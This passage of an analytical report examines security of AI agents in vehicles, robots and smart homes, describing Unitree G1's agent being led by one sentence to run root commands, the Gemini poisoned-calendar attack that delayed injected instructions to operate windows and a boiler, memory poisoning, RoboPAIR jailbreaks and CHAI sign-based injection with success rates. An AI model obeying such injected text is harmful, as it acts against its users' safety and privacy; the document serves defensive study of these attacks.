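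Eslami and Yu (2025) argue in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* that these difficulties arise because ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN regulations treat a car as a set of deterministic components, which always respond to the same input in the same way. An AI agent keeps memories, interprets what people want and pursues goals. An attacker can distort any of these without breaking into a computer or forging a message on the CAN bus, and Eslami and Yu say the existing rules give engineers no way to analyse such failures.

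Researchers have examined a design in which a car has two AI agents. One talks to the driver and remembers preferences, and the other proposes how the car should drive. A third component, which uses fixed rules and no AI, checks each proposal against limits such as safe acceleration and distance before the proposal reaches the ordinary driving software.

In one experiment, researchers put a false note about the car's condition into the first agent's memory and ran eight driving scenarios with the language model Llama 3.1. Target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In another experiment, they gave the driving agent false information from roadside equipment. Its proposed speed dropped from about 90 to 36 km/h on one highway and from 45 to 9 km/h on a residential street. The rule-based check approved all of these speeds because none broke a physical limit.

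The experiments are small, and they show speeds proposed by one model rather than the behaviour of a real car. But they expose a serious weakness in that kind of check. A car doing 36 km/h among others doing 90 is in danger of being hit from behind, even though 36 is a safe speed for its brakes. A useful action gate needs to account for the surrounding traffic.

Eslami and Yu also score fifteen threats to agents in six settings, from a human driver with a simple assistant to a self-driving car with a highly capable agent. Each score is the sum of ratings for safety, stealth, persistence and distortion of the agent's goals, and falls between 4 and 16. False memories score 4 in the mildest setting and 15 in the most dangerous. These scores are the researchers' judgements, so they don't prove that the danger grows by that much. They also leave out the attacker's effort, which the car industry's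 method rates on five separate scales.

Their criticism is partly right, but it proves less than they suggest. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a damage scenario by the harm to a road user and a threat scenario by what could cause it. Neither definition requires the machine to be predictable. An engineer can list "the car travels far below the speed of surrounding traffic" as a damage scenario without knowing whether a false memory, a forged road sign or a broken sensor will cause it. The list of threats in UN Regulation 155 also includes accepting information from an untrusted source, which describes the roadside experiment well.

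Trust boundaries also stay the same however the planner reasons. A household robot's maker can list its motors, the heat and force they can deliver, and the messages that reach them, even though nobody can list every plan the robot might produce. Eslami and Yu rely on the same idea in their design, where neither agent can command the brakes or steering directly and fixed rules check every proposal at a boundary.

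Testing is the harder problem. A brake computer that rejects an unsigned file once will normally reject it again, but a planner may refuse a hidden instruction a hundred times and then follow it when the attacker changes a few words. An approval authority that tests a sample of protections on one vehicle would therefore learn much less about the planner than about the brake computer. It would learn more by assuming that the planner has been hijacked and testing whether the action gate still prevents harm.

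Frequent updates make this worse. Carmakers must notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's security, and the authority may ask for further tests. This is manageable when a design changes once a year, but an AI developer may replace a planner's model every few months, and each new model can respond differently to the same attack. A separate gate would also help here, because the maker could keep it fixed while changing the planner behind it.

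### Have the rules made cars more secure?

The regulation has changed what carmakers sell. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the popular petrol Macan in the European Union rather than redesign its older electronics to meet the rules, but continued selling it elsewhere. The withdrawal shows that carmakers cannot ignore the regulation, but it does not show that the Macan was easier to hack than the cars that replaced it. Porsche may have found it too expensive to produce the required evidence for an old design.

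Testing before production is the most plausible way for the rules to prevent attacks, because it can reveal a flaw before anyone owns the car. The manufacturer still has to fix the flaw, however. Testers hired by Fiat Chrysler found the Jeep's open port 18 months before cars already on the road were fixed. Under the UN regulation, the company would have had to deal with those cars within a reasonable time and report to an authority that could withdraw its certificate. That might well have shortened the delay, although the company could have argued about what counted as "reasonable".

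Researchers have continued to find serious flaws since the rules took effect. Subaru's staff portal gave access to cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, which applies the regulation. The case shows the limits of examining a company's procedures, because a carmaker can have a sound process for assessing its servers and still overlook one website. Some of the cars were probably older than the rules, so the case is not evidence that an authority had approved a vulnerable design.

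Counts of published flaws cannot show whether the regulation has made cars more secure. The Swedish researchers who analysed reported car vulnerabilities did not separate approved vehicles from others. Even if they had, a rise in reports could mean either that cars were getting less secure or that more people were looking for flaws, which the regulation requires carmakers to do. Known attacks on cars in ordinary use are too rare for a useful before-and-after comparison. Comparing the countries that adopted the rules with the United States is also difficult, because they differ in the cars people buy and the online services that come with them.

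The yearly reports that carmakers send to approval authorities may contain better evidence. They cover new attacks and whether the protections still work, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. Authorities could release totals without naming companies or describing flaws. If the totals included how long repairs took and what share of cars received them, outsiders could at least see whether carmakers now act faster than Fiat Chrysler did.

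## Unitree robots, 2025 and 2026: ordinary software flaws in machines that walk

Walking robots fall outside UN Regulation 155, so most of what the public knows about their security comes from researchers who bought one and took it apart. They often choose Unitree robots, which are affordable and easy to get. The company sells four-legged robots, such as the Go2 and B2, and humanoids, such as the G1 and H1. All its models run firmware derived from one codebase, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, so a single flaw can affect several of them.

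Unitree's long list of published flaws does not show that it is the least secure maker. The security company IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from SoftBank, Universal Robots and others in 2017 and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) alleges that Unitree's G1 covertly sends out sensor data, yet he calls its security architecture the most mature his team had observed in commercial robotics. Because he founded a robot-security company, he has more reason to find faults than to praise a manufacturer.

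### September 2025: the Wi-Fi setup

To connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi, the owner sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that a stranger could use this setup step to take complete control of the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains. The robots encrypted the exchange with keys built into the firmware, so anyone who had those keys could pass as an authorised user, much as with the KARR car alarms. The robots also didn't check the name and password before using them, so an attacker could insert commands, which ran as root, the account that can change anything on a computer.

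The second fault closely resembles SQL injection, which programmers have long known how to prevent. Wi-Fi software only has to pass a password along, whereas a planner has to interpret the messages it reads.

Bluetooth's short range limits which robots one attacker can reach, but an infected robot can walk and has Bluetooth of its own. The researchers warned that it could find other robots nearby and take them over without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a real attacker could also block firmware updates without the owner noticing. An over-the-air fix would then miss robots that had already been hijacked. He was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored his attempts to warn them.

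Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, and they published on September 20. Nine days later Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them "in the near future".

It is unclear how well those fixes worked. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by Benn Jordan and includes a picture of commands running through a robot dog's Wi-Fi password. The article appeared in May 2026, almost eight months after the disclosure, but Jordan's robot may have had old firmware, so the picture does not prove that the fixes failed.

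### December 2025: one sentence to the AI agent

At the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg, three researchers connected with the Chinese security company Darknavy presented several more ways to take over Unitree's humanoids. heise online's *39C3* reports that the G1's handheld remote control used unencrypted radio signals with very weak checks on the sender. In a recorded demonstration, they used this weakness to control a G1 without its pairing password. They also found that an outsider could often work out the password for remote access from the robot's serial number.

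The most important finding in *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, concerns the G1's AI agent, which uses a ChatGPT language model to turn spoken requests into actions. A single spoken or typed sentence led the agent to run commands on the robot's computer as root. By combining this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, the researchers could take over any G1 connected to the internet, with access to its camera and speaker.

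The researchers call the attack both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. The right term depends on whether the owner or a visitor says the sentence, but the agent has the same privileges in both cases.

Those privileges make this the most important case in Unitree's record, because they let an attacker go from manipulating the agent with prompts to running code on the robot. A prompt can only make an agent misuse the tools it has. If the G1's agent could only choose from a list of movements and spoken replies, a malicious prompt might make the robot walk at the wrong moment, which could be dangerous near a staircase, but the owner could stop the attack by ending the conversation. An intruder with root can install software that survives a restart, copy stored passwords and watch through the camera. The intruder also no longer needs the language model, so the model's training to refuse harmful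 requests offers no protection.

An attacker with root access can also rewrite any safety check on the same computer, so an action gate there cannot restrain a hijacked planner. The gate therefore needs its own processor, which should reject new firmware from the planner's computer unless the maker has signed it. A sentence in conversation with the G1 was enough to reach its operating system, whereas in the Jeep, the researchers had to alter a second chip's firmware to get past the radio.

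The talk also included a G1 that punched a dummy hard when it heard a codeword. The researchers had modified the robot's firmware to make it do this, after two weeks of work on its motion software. The demonstration shows what the motors can do under hostile software, but not that a stranger could make an unmodified G1 hit someone by speaking to it.

The standard remedy for excess privilege is the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. A voice agent that makes a robot wave or fetch something needs a short list of actions, with limits on speed and force that it cannot change. It does not need root access, and it rarely needs a general tool for running commands. David C doubts that anyone can fully cure prompt injection in the model, but permissions are ordinary software that a maker can correct. Strangers might still be able to mislead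 an agent with corrected permissions, but they could no longer use it to take over the whole computer.

Restricting an agent to a short list of tasks makes it less flexible. Researchers buy robots partly to experiment, and an agent that can write and run its own programs can attempt tasks that aren't on the list. A maker could still allow this by running those programs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the system with no access to passwords, firmware or motor limits. For a robot in a home or a police station, the short list is the better default.

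Unitree told the researchers that it could close the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. heise online reports no such answer about the agent, and it is unclear whether Unitree has reduced the agent's privileges. The researchers said the company had begun to build a dedicated security team only in 2025 and had put its intellectual property ahead of its users' safety. Their work supports the second criticism, because Unitree had hidden the G1's motion software behind a custom system with about 80 instructions, built only to hinder reverse engineering, while it left the radio link unencrypted.

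### August 2026: a better response to familiar faults

On August 27, 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a separate version of the humanoid. Both reached the computer that controls the robot's movement, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports.

One of them went through the robot's chat software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes how someone on a nearby network could misuse the software's upload feature to reach a service that runs scripts as root. The attack did not require misleading a language model, but as in December, software meant for conversation gave access to a part of the system with unrestricted privileges. Running that service with fewer privileges would have limited the damage.

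The other attack began over Bluetooth. The robot accepted the first setup message without pairing but required a secret key for later steps. By this time each robot seems to have had its own key material, an improvement on the built-in keys of 2025. But Unitree's cloud service undid much of the benefit by giving a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking ownership. Kia's dealer website had the same kind of authorisation fault. The intruder then gained root access through a memory error in the Wi-Fi setup code, which had contained a different flaw in 2025.

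Laflamme showed that one hijacked G1 could pass the attack to another. He tried this with only two robots in one room, so his test provides little evidence of how far an attack would spread among robots that rarely meet.

Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and he confirmed that this broke the attack he had demonstrated. But anyone who had already collected a robot's key could still use it. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1, which reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, although Laflamme has not tested it. He praised the company's security team, which paid him $6,700 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

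*CVE-2026-27509*, an entry from Croatia's cybersecurity response team, CERT.hr, describes a flaw in the Go2. The robot's internal message system, like the CAN bus, accepted instructions without authenticating the sender. Someone on a nearby network could store a program on the robot that would run as root when a person pressed a particular button on the controller.

On October 24, 2026, another Go2 flaw became public, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists five affected firmware versions, no fixed version and no known attacks. The same page includes an AI-generated suggestion to upgrade to version 1.1.11.5 for the official fix, which an owner could easily mistake for confirmation from Unitree. Even a genuine fix would arrive through an update process that had exposed key material, as AHA! disclosed in February.

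### A military robot with no login

In July 2026 INCIBE published three flaws that Spanish researchers had found in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), the robot's administration page and control interface required no login. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.

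The other two flaws concerned the link between the robot and its operator. One allowed a modified app to join a live session without the operator noticing. The other, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, because the robot could not cryptographically verify who had sent a message or whether it had been altered.

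An operator who has lost the connection also cannot use an emergency stop that depends on it. A physical button on the robot or a separate authenticated radio link would help, though someone would have to get close to an out-of-control robot to press the button. The stop should also lower the robot safely rather than just cut the power, because a robot that loses power on a staircase could fall.

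INCIBE's advisory reports no fix, as Modern Robotics noted on December 4, 2026. Ghost Robotics may have told its military customers about one privately, but an outside buyer has no public evidence of it.

### Repairs without a recall

Carmakers have also been slow to respond to researchers. Fiat Chrysler received the first report from Miller and Valasek in October 2014 and released an update in July 2015. Unitree was not unusually slow by that standard, since the Bluetooth flaw became public only about four months after it was first reported. Unitree's silence was the bigger problem, because Makris and Finisterre could not coordinate their publication with a repair, as Miller and Valasek had, and published while the robots were still vulnerable.

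The responses to publication differed even more. Within days of the *Wired* article, Sprint had blocked the long-range route to the Jeeps and a regulator had obtained a recall. No comparable recall followed the Unitree disclosures. The company announced fixes on social media, but there is no public count of how many robots received them. Tesla also repaired its cars without a recall in 2016, but it sent the update to every Model S and Model X within ten days.

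A recall would help most with the G1's radio, because a manufacturer would normally have to offer a free remedy for a safety defect, even if that meant replacing a part. Under Unitree's answer, existing G1 owners keep the flaw unless they stop using the radio or buy a newer robot. It is uncertain whether the flaw would legally count as a safety defect, since the Jeep recall didn't settle that question.

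In the meantime, owners have to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advised them in 2025 to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Both steps make sense against the Bluetooth flaws, but neither stops someone from speaking to the robot or, with some robots, misleading it with printed signs. He also said owners would need to hack their own robots to secure them properly, which is beyond most buyers. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* recommends that organisations with many robots plan how to keep operating if the whole fleet has to go offline, which is sound advice for any business whose robots share one codebase.

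Repairs that a company makes on its own servers require no action from owners. Unitree's cloud check took effect this way, as did Shark's repair of its vacuum service on July 20, 2026. However, such repairs cannot correct a memory error inside a robot or reduce the privileges of an agent that runs there.

### Counting robot vulnerabilities

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics gives the results of the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16:

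| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required physical access to the hardware, which is strong evidence against the old objection that attackers need it. The remaining 229 probably include many flaws, such as Unitree's firmware weakness, that an attacker can use only after getting some other access to the machine's software.

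The 65.5% figure is more useful than the 79.1% to someone buying a robot because it covers only robots and counts only flaws that can be exploited without a login or a mistake by the user. If the larger total behind the 79.1% includes the 255 robot records, they make up only 22% of it, and much of the rest concerns AI software, which often runs on networked servers.

These percentages don't measure the chance that somebody will hijack a particular robot. Each record counts once, whether it affects ten laboratory machines or an entire product line. Researchers also test what they can afford, so the database probably contains more about Unitree than about makers whose robots are far more expensive or hard to buy. A company with no records may have secure products, or nobody may have looked at them. The physical safety figure is the group's own assessment of what could happen, and the group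 stresses that it does not describe proven attacks.

The 50.2% of robot flaws without a confirmed fix may include some that the maker repaired without announcing it. The G1 firmware of September 2026 is a borderline case, since Unitree has released it but the person who found the flaw has not tested it. A flaw with a confirmed fix can also still exist on thousands of robots whose owners never installed the update. In AI software, 90% of flaws have a confirmed fix, compared with 49.8% in robots. Some of that gap may exist because many AI developers publish their code, where anyone can see a repair, while robot makers usually keep their firmware closed. Even so, a buyer who cannot find out whether a maker has repaired a known flaw has good reason to choose another robot.

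VicOne, the car-security company, had a large part in this work. Modern Robotics describes the database as built with the company's help, but the group's profile on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, where it is listed as *robotichackingcommunity*, names the researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory as the organisers of its robot-hacking village. VicOne is expanding from cars to robots, so it benefits when manufacturers worry about robot security. Outsiders can check the database's records against the original advisories, so this interest is no reason to dismiss it. The figure of 81 flaws with possible safety effects calls for more caution because it depends on the group's judgement.

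## Google's Gemini assistant, 2025: a calendar invitation that operated a home

Unitree could have made its G1 robot much safer by removing the voice agent's root access. Google had fewer permissions to remove from its Gemini assistant, which could read a user's calendar and operate the lights, boiler and windows at home because users wanted it to. In 2025, three researchers showed that a stranger could make the assistant use those permissions.

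The researchers staged the attack in a Tel Aviv apartment. The lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on, all without the residents asking, according to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). The researchers believe it was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) explains how it worked and describes other attacks that used Gemini to delete appointments, steal email subject lines and stream live video of the user. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

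### How an invitation reached the boiler

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A central model, the orchestrator, interacts with the user, plans each task and calls specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and Google Home.

The attacker sent the user a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to the orchestrator, which treated the attacker's text as the user's request. After the user's next polite reply, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which operated the device as it would for any other request.

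Google had anticipated part of this. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and agents did not share their working material. But each agent still sent its output to the orchestrator, and here that output contained the attack. Google lacked the needed protection at that trust boundary, where a stranger's words arrived in the same form as a report from one of Google's own components.

Google had also prevented injected text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent. The researchers got around this by delaying the action until the user spoke again. The delay also hid the cause from the user, who asked about meetings, received a normal answer and then saw the windows open. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated this technique against Gemini in February 2024, a year before the three researchers reported their attacks to Google.

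An attacker needed only an ordinary computer, the victim's email address and some plain English. Rehberger thought a real attack might still take some effort. Google's Andy Wen objected that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. They answered that some of their attacks had used an email subject or a document title instead. That answer is weaker for the home devices, which the paper describes reaching only through calendar invitations. But a calendar may automatically accept invitations from people its owner has dealt with before, and Nassi and colleagues point out that a former friend or a spouse may have a motive for an attack.

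### Rating fourteen threats

Nassi and colleagues adapted the car industry's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) method for threats to people who use Gemini. They kept its four kinds of harm but rated each on five levels, from negligible to critical. They took the highest rating as the threat's impact.

For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. A high score means an easy attack, the reverse of the points in the car standard. Five factors resemble the standard's own, and the sixth measures how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the victim's part:

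(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Only phishing scored lower, because the victim has to hand over personal details. The researchers then combined likelihood and impact in a matrix, and later repeated the assessment assuming the assistant had better defences.

| Threats | Risk at the time | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Live video of the user, opened windows, stolen emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
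| Stolen meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive speech, boiler switched on, lights switched on or off, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted or added appointments, a file downloaded to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of threats are rated high to critical, but 10 of the 14 it lists, or 71%, have those ratings. Some of the listed threats also go beyond the team's own experiments. Another researcher had already shown the disinformation attack, and the paper presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks the team had carried out.

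The researchers rated opening the windows as a critical privacy risk because somebody could photograph the resident at home. They rated the risk of a burglar climbing in one level lower, as severe. That risk depends on what opens, since raised shutters expose a room to view but may leave the glass closed. The researchers reserved a critical safety rating for threats to life, such as the hijacking of a moving car.

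The dispute over calendar settings makes little difference to these ratings. If the settings lower the score for any one factor by a point, the average drops to about 2.3 and the attack becomes "likely". The rating for the windows then falls from critical to very high, while the boiler and lights stay at high.

The lower ratings in the last column are much less certain. They assume a combination of defences that isolates agents from each other, limits how many can run after one request, filters their inputs and outputs, and compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. The assistant would also need the user's confirmation before acting on outside material. Nassi and colleagues estimated that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. That gives an average of 7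 ÷ 6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the windows and the live video to a high risk. The researchers did not test these defences, and Google's repairs were somewhat different.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and install defences. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five that it had added to Gemini, on top of training the model to resist such attacks:

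- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions, check emails and files and filter out harmful content.
- Extra instructions placed around that content remind Gemini to keep to the user's task.
- Another filter removes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.
- A notice tells the user when one of these defences has stopped an attack.

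In its reply to the researchers, printed in the paper, Google added that confirmation would cover device control and actions that cross from one application to another. It said that all users had the new defences before the attacks became public in August.

The same reply calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them in an apartment. Google reran the original attacks and many variations and reported that its defences were robust, but it did not publish how many variations it tried or how many succeeded. Wen told WIRED that criminals had not exploited the flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

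In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". The company catalogues new attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its classifiers on the results. Because retraining takes time, Google can also respond to an urgent threat by changing central rules about which tools Gemini may use and in what order. It tests each defence by running simulated attacks with the defence on and off. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often they still succeed.

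### A "yes" to the wrong question

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon found a way past the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by his employer, the security company SafeBreach, reports that Gemini refused the original kind of delayed action every time he tried it. But a variant delivered through ordinary message notifications made Gemini treat a user's "yes" as approval for a device action the user had not knowingly agreed to, which let him operate windows, lights and a boiler again.

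He could also store false information in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule recurring actions, which the attacks in the first study had not achieved. The memory is tied to the user's account, so false information planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's computer and smart speaker.

Yair told Google about this on August 17, 2025, the same month the first attacks became public. He had found the weakness by trial and error, which is a reason to doubt the first study's estimate that attackers would need rare expertise and costly equipment once good defences were in place. However, Google had not adopted exactly the defences the study proposed. Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved classifier stopped the new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Google made this repair on its servers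 too, and researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

Some other calendar attacks on Gemini did not involve home devices. The University of Hong Kong's security alert *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* describes one that let outsiders access private meeting details and create deceptive appointments.

### When asking the user works

Asking for confirmation can stop an attack that no classifier recognises, as long as the person asked understands the request and is paying attention. Gavish counts confirmation among Google's "deterministic" defences, which follow fixed rules, but those rules only determine when the software asks, not how the person answers.

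The wording of the request strongly affects whether people approve unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent doing office work. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. Those who also saw the exact details, the original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The approval rate was 24.2% when the screen organised the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence.

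Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the study was small and the margin of error includes zero. People took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, and they turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

A physical action is often easier to describe than a misuse of office data. A resident who is asked "Open the four living-room windows now?" knows nearly everything about the action, whereas "Allow Gemini to use Google Home?" could refer to a lamp. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, suggests that a request should also show whether the action can be undone. In a home, though, the answer may depend on the circumstances. A resident can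 close a window again, but a burglar waiting outside may already have climbed in.

Even clear approval requests can fail to protect people who see too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In the middle of each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

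Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than at home. But that doesn't easily explain why refusals became rarer as the requests accumulated. Users rejected 39% of the overall plans the agent proposed, which suggests they look closely at some requests, although a person may reject a plan simply because another approach would be better.

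Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same dilemma in design, where an "always allow" option reduces interruptions but silently extends what the agent may do.

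A home assistant should therefore ask for confirmation only before operating devices that could cause harm, such as windows, locks, ovens and heating. Nassi and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation when an operation involves outside material, which would leave many direct requests uninterrupted. But people use an assistant largely to read messages and invitations, so much of what it does may involve outside material. Combining the two rules would mean fewer interruptions, because the assistant would ask only when outside material is present and the device could cause harm.

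Users also have to be paying attention when the action happens. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* says the later attack was especially worrying for people using Gemini hands-free, for example while driving. They may answer a spoken question without looking at the screen. In a safer system, ordinary software would write the request from the actual device command, show it in a separate dialog box, and accept only a tap there. Even if an attacker controlled what the model wrote in the conversation, the model could not change the question or supply the answer. A driver would have to wait until the car had stopped, which is reasonable for opening a window at home but would be irritating for every lamp.

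If a user approves a recurring task once, the assistant may carry it out weeks later when nobody is watching. For anything hazardous, it should ask again just before it acts and treat silence as a refusal. Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, but then the action goes ahead unless the user stops it. They left the countdown out of their risk estimates because it places the burden on the user. That objection also applies in part to the confirmations they included.

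### What the Jeep's repair could prove

Nassi and colleagues hoped their study would change attitudes to AI assistants the way the 2015 Jeep attack had changed attitudes to connected cars. In both attacks, an outsider operated a machine from a distance, but the two required very different repairs.

The researchers who took over the Jeep used an open port and a chip that accepted altered firmware. In the Tel Aviv apartment, every program worked as designed, and the shutters and boiler responded to a valid command from their owner's account. The shutters and boiler didn't need a patch. Google could change Gemini for everyone at once, whereas Jeep owners had to install an update or visit a dealer.

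Designing the repair still took time. Google said in June 2025, about four months after the first report, that it had deployed defences. About three months passed between Yair's second report and the confirmed fix. Both periods were shorter than the nine months Fiat Chrysler took after the researchers' first report, but far longer than the two days Sprint took.

People could also check that Sprint's block worked. Once the network refused connections to the port, every long-range attack that depended on it failed, however skilfully written. Google could show that particular messages no longer worked, but the next attacker could choose different words or another source of text, as Yair did. Google could offer stronger evidence by letting outside testers attack each new version of Gemini and publishing how often they succeeded, though even a very low success rate would leave some risk.

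Google's repair also covered only its own assistant. Other companies' agents can now operate devices through Google Home too, and a classifier inside Gemini does not examine the messages those agents read. Google already blocks them from unlocking doors. It could extend that block to windows and heating, and apply it in the Google Home service, which receives every agent's commands.

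## CHAI and related experiments: when a robot obeys a sign

The calendar attack on Gemini came through a Google account, where Google could filter incoming content. A robot's camera also captures any text on the walls, parcels and vehicles around it. If the robot's planner can interpret that text, a stranger may be able to redirect the robot by putting up a sign.

### How a sign becomes an instruction

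Many robot planners are now vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A vision encoder converts each image into the same kind of numbers the model uses for words. The model then processes the image and the owner's request together and writes an answer, such as "stop" or "turn left". Nothing in this combined input reliably marks words on a wall as coming from a stranger rather than the owner. Other robots use separate software to extract text from the camera image and pass it to an ordinary language model, which has the same weakness.

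Early research on manipulating robots through language focused on the person giving the orders. In 2024, a program called RoboPAIR used one language model to write and improve jailbreaks for another. Robey reports in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that it worked on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and Unitree's Go2. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, the team could read all of the self-driving model's code and part of the wheeled robot's, but could only exchange messages with the Go2. None of the three manufacturers replied to requests for comment.

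Other researchers have since jailbroken robots by voice and adapted jailbreaks to models that generate movements directly. In December 2025, Qu and colleagues went further and took control of the whole computer in Unitree's G1 robot with a single sentence to its agent. In each case the attacker addressed the robot as a user would. Putting up a sign is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never has to talk to the robot and can be miles away when it drives past.

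### The CHAI experiments

The first academic study of such signs began with an idea from a graduate student in a security course, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The team presented it at an IEEE security conference in 2026. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on three kinds of task:

- A drone in an emergency has to land on one of two roofs. One is empty and the other is crowded, and the sign is on the crowded one.
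- A car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and a sign directs it to move.
- A drone searches for a police car, and an ordinary car carries misleading lettering.

The drone images came from simulators and the driving images from photographs of real streets, with the signs added digitally. For a physical test, the team put printed signs in a university corridor where another vehicle blocked a small robotic car. An automated search tried different wordings and designs and kept those that worked best on the model.

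The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted when tested on images left out of the search.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police-car search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
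| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images without a sign and in 51.3% with one, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave that answer without a sign but was much easier to hijack with one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it reads text better.

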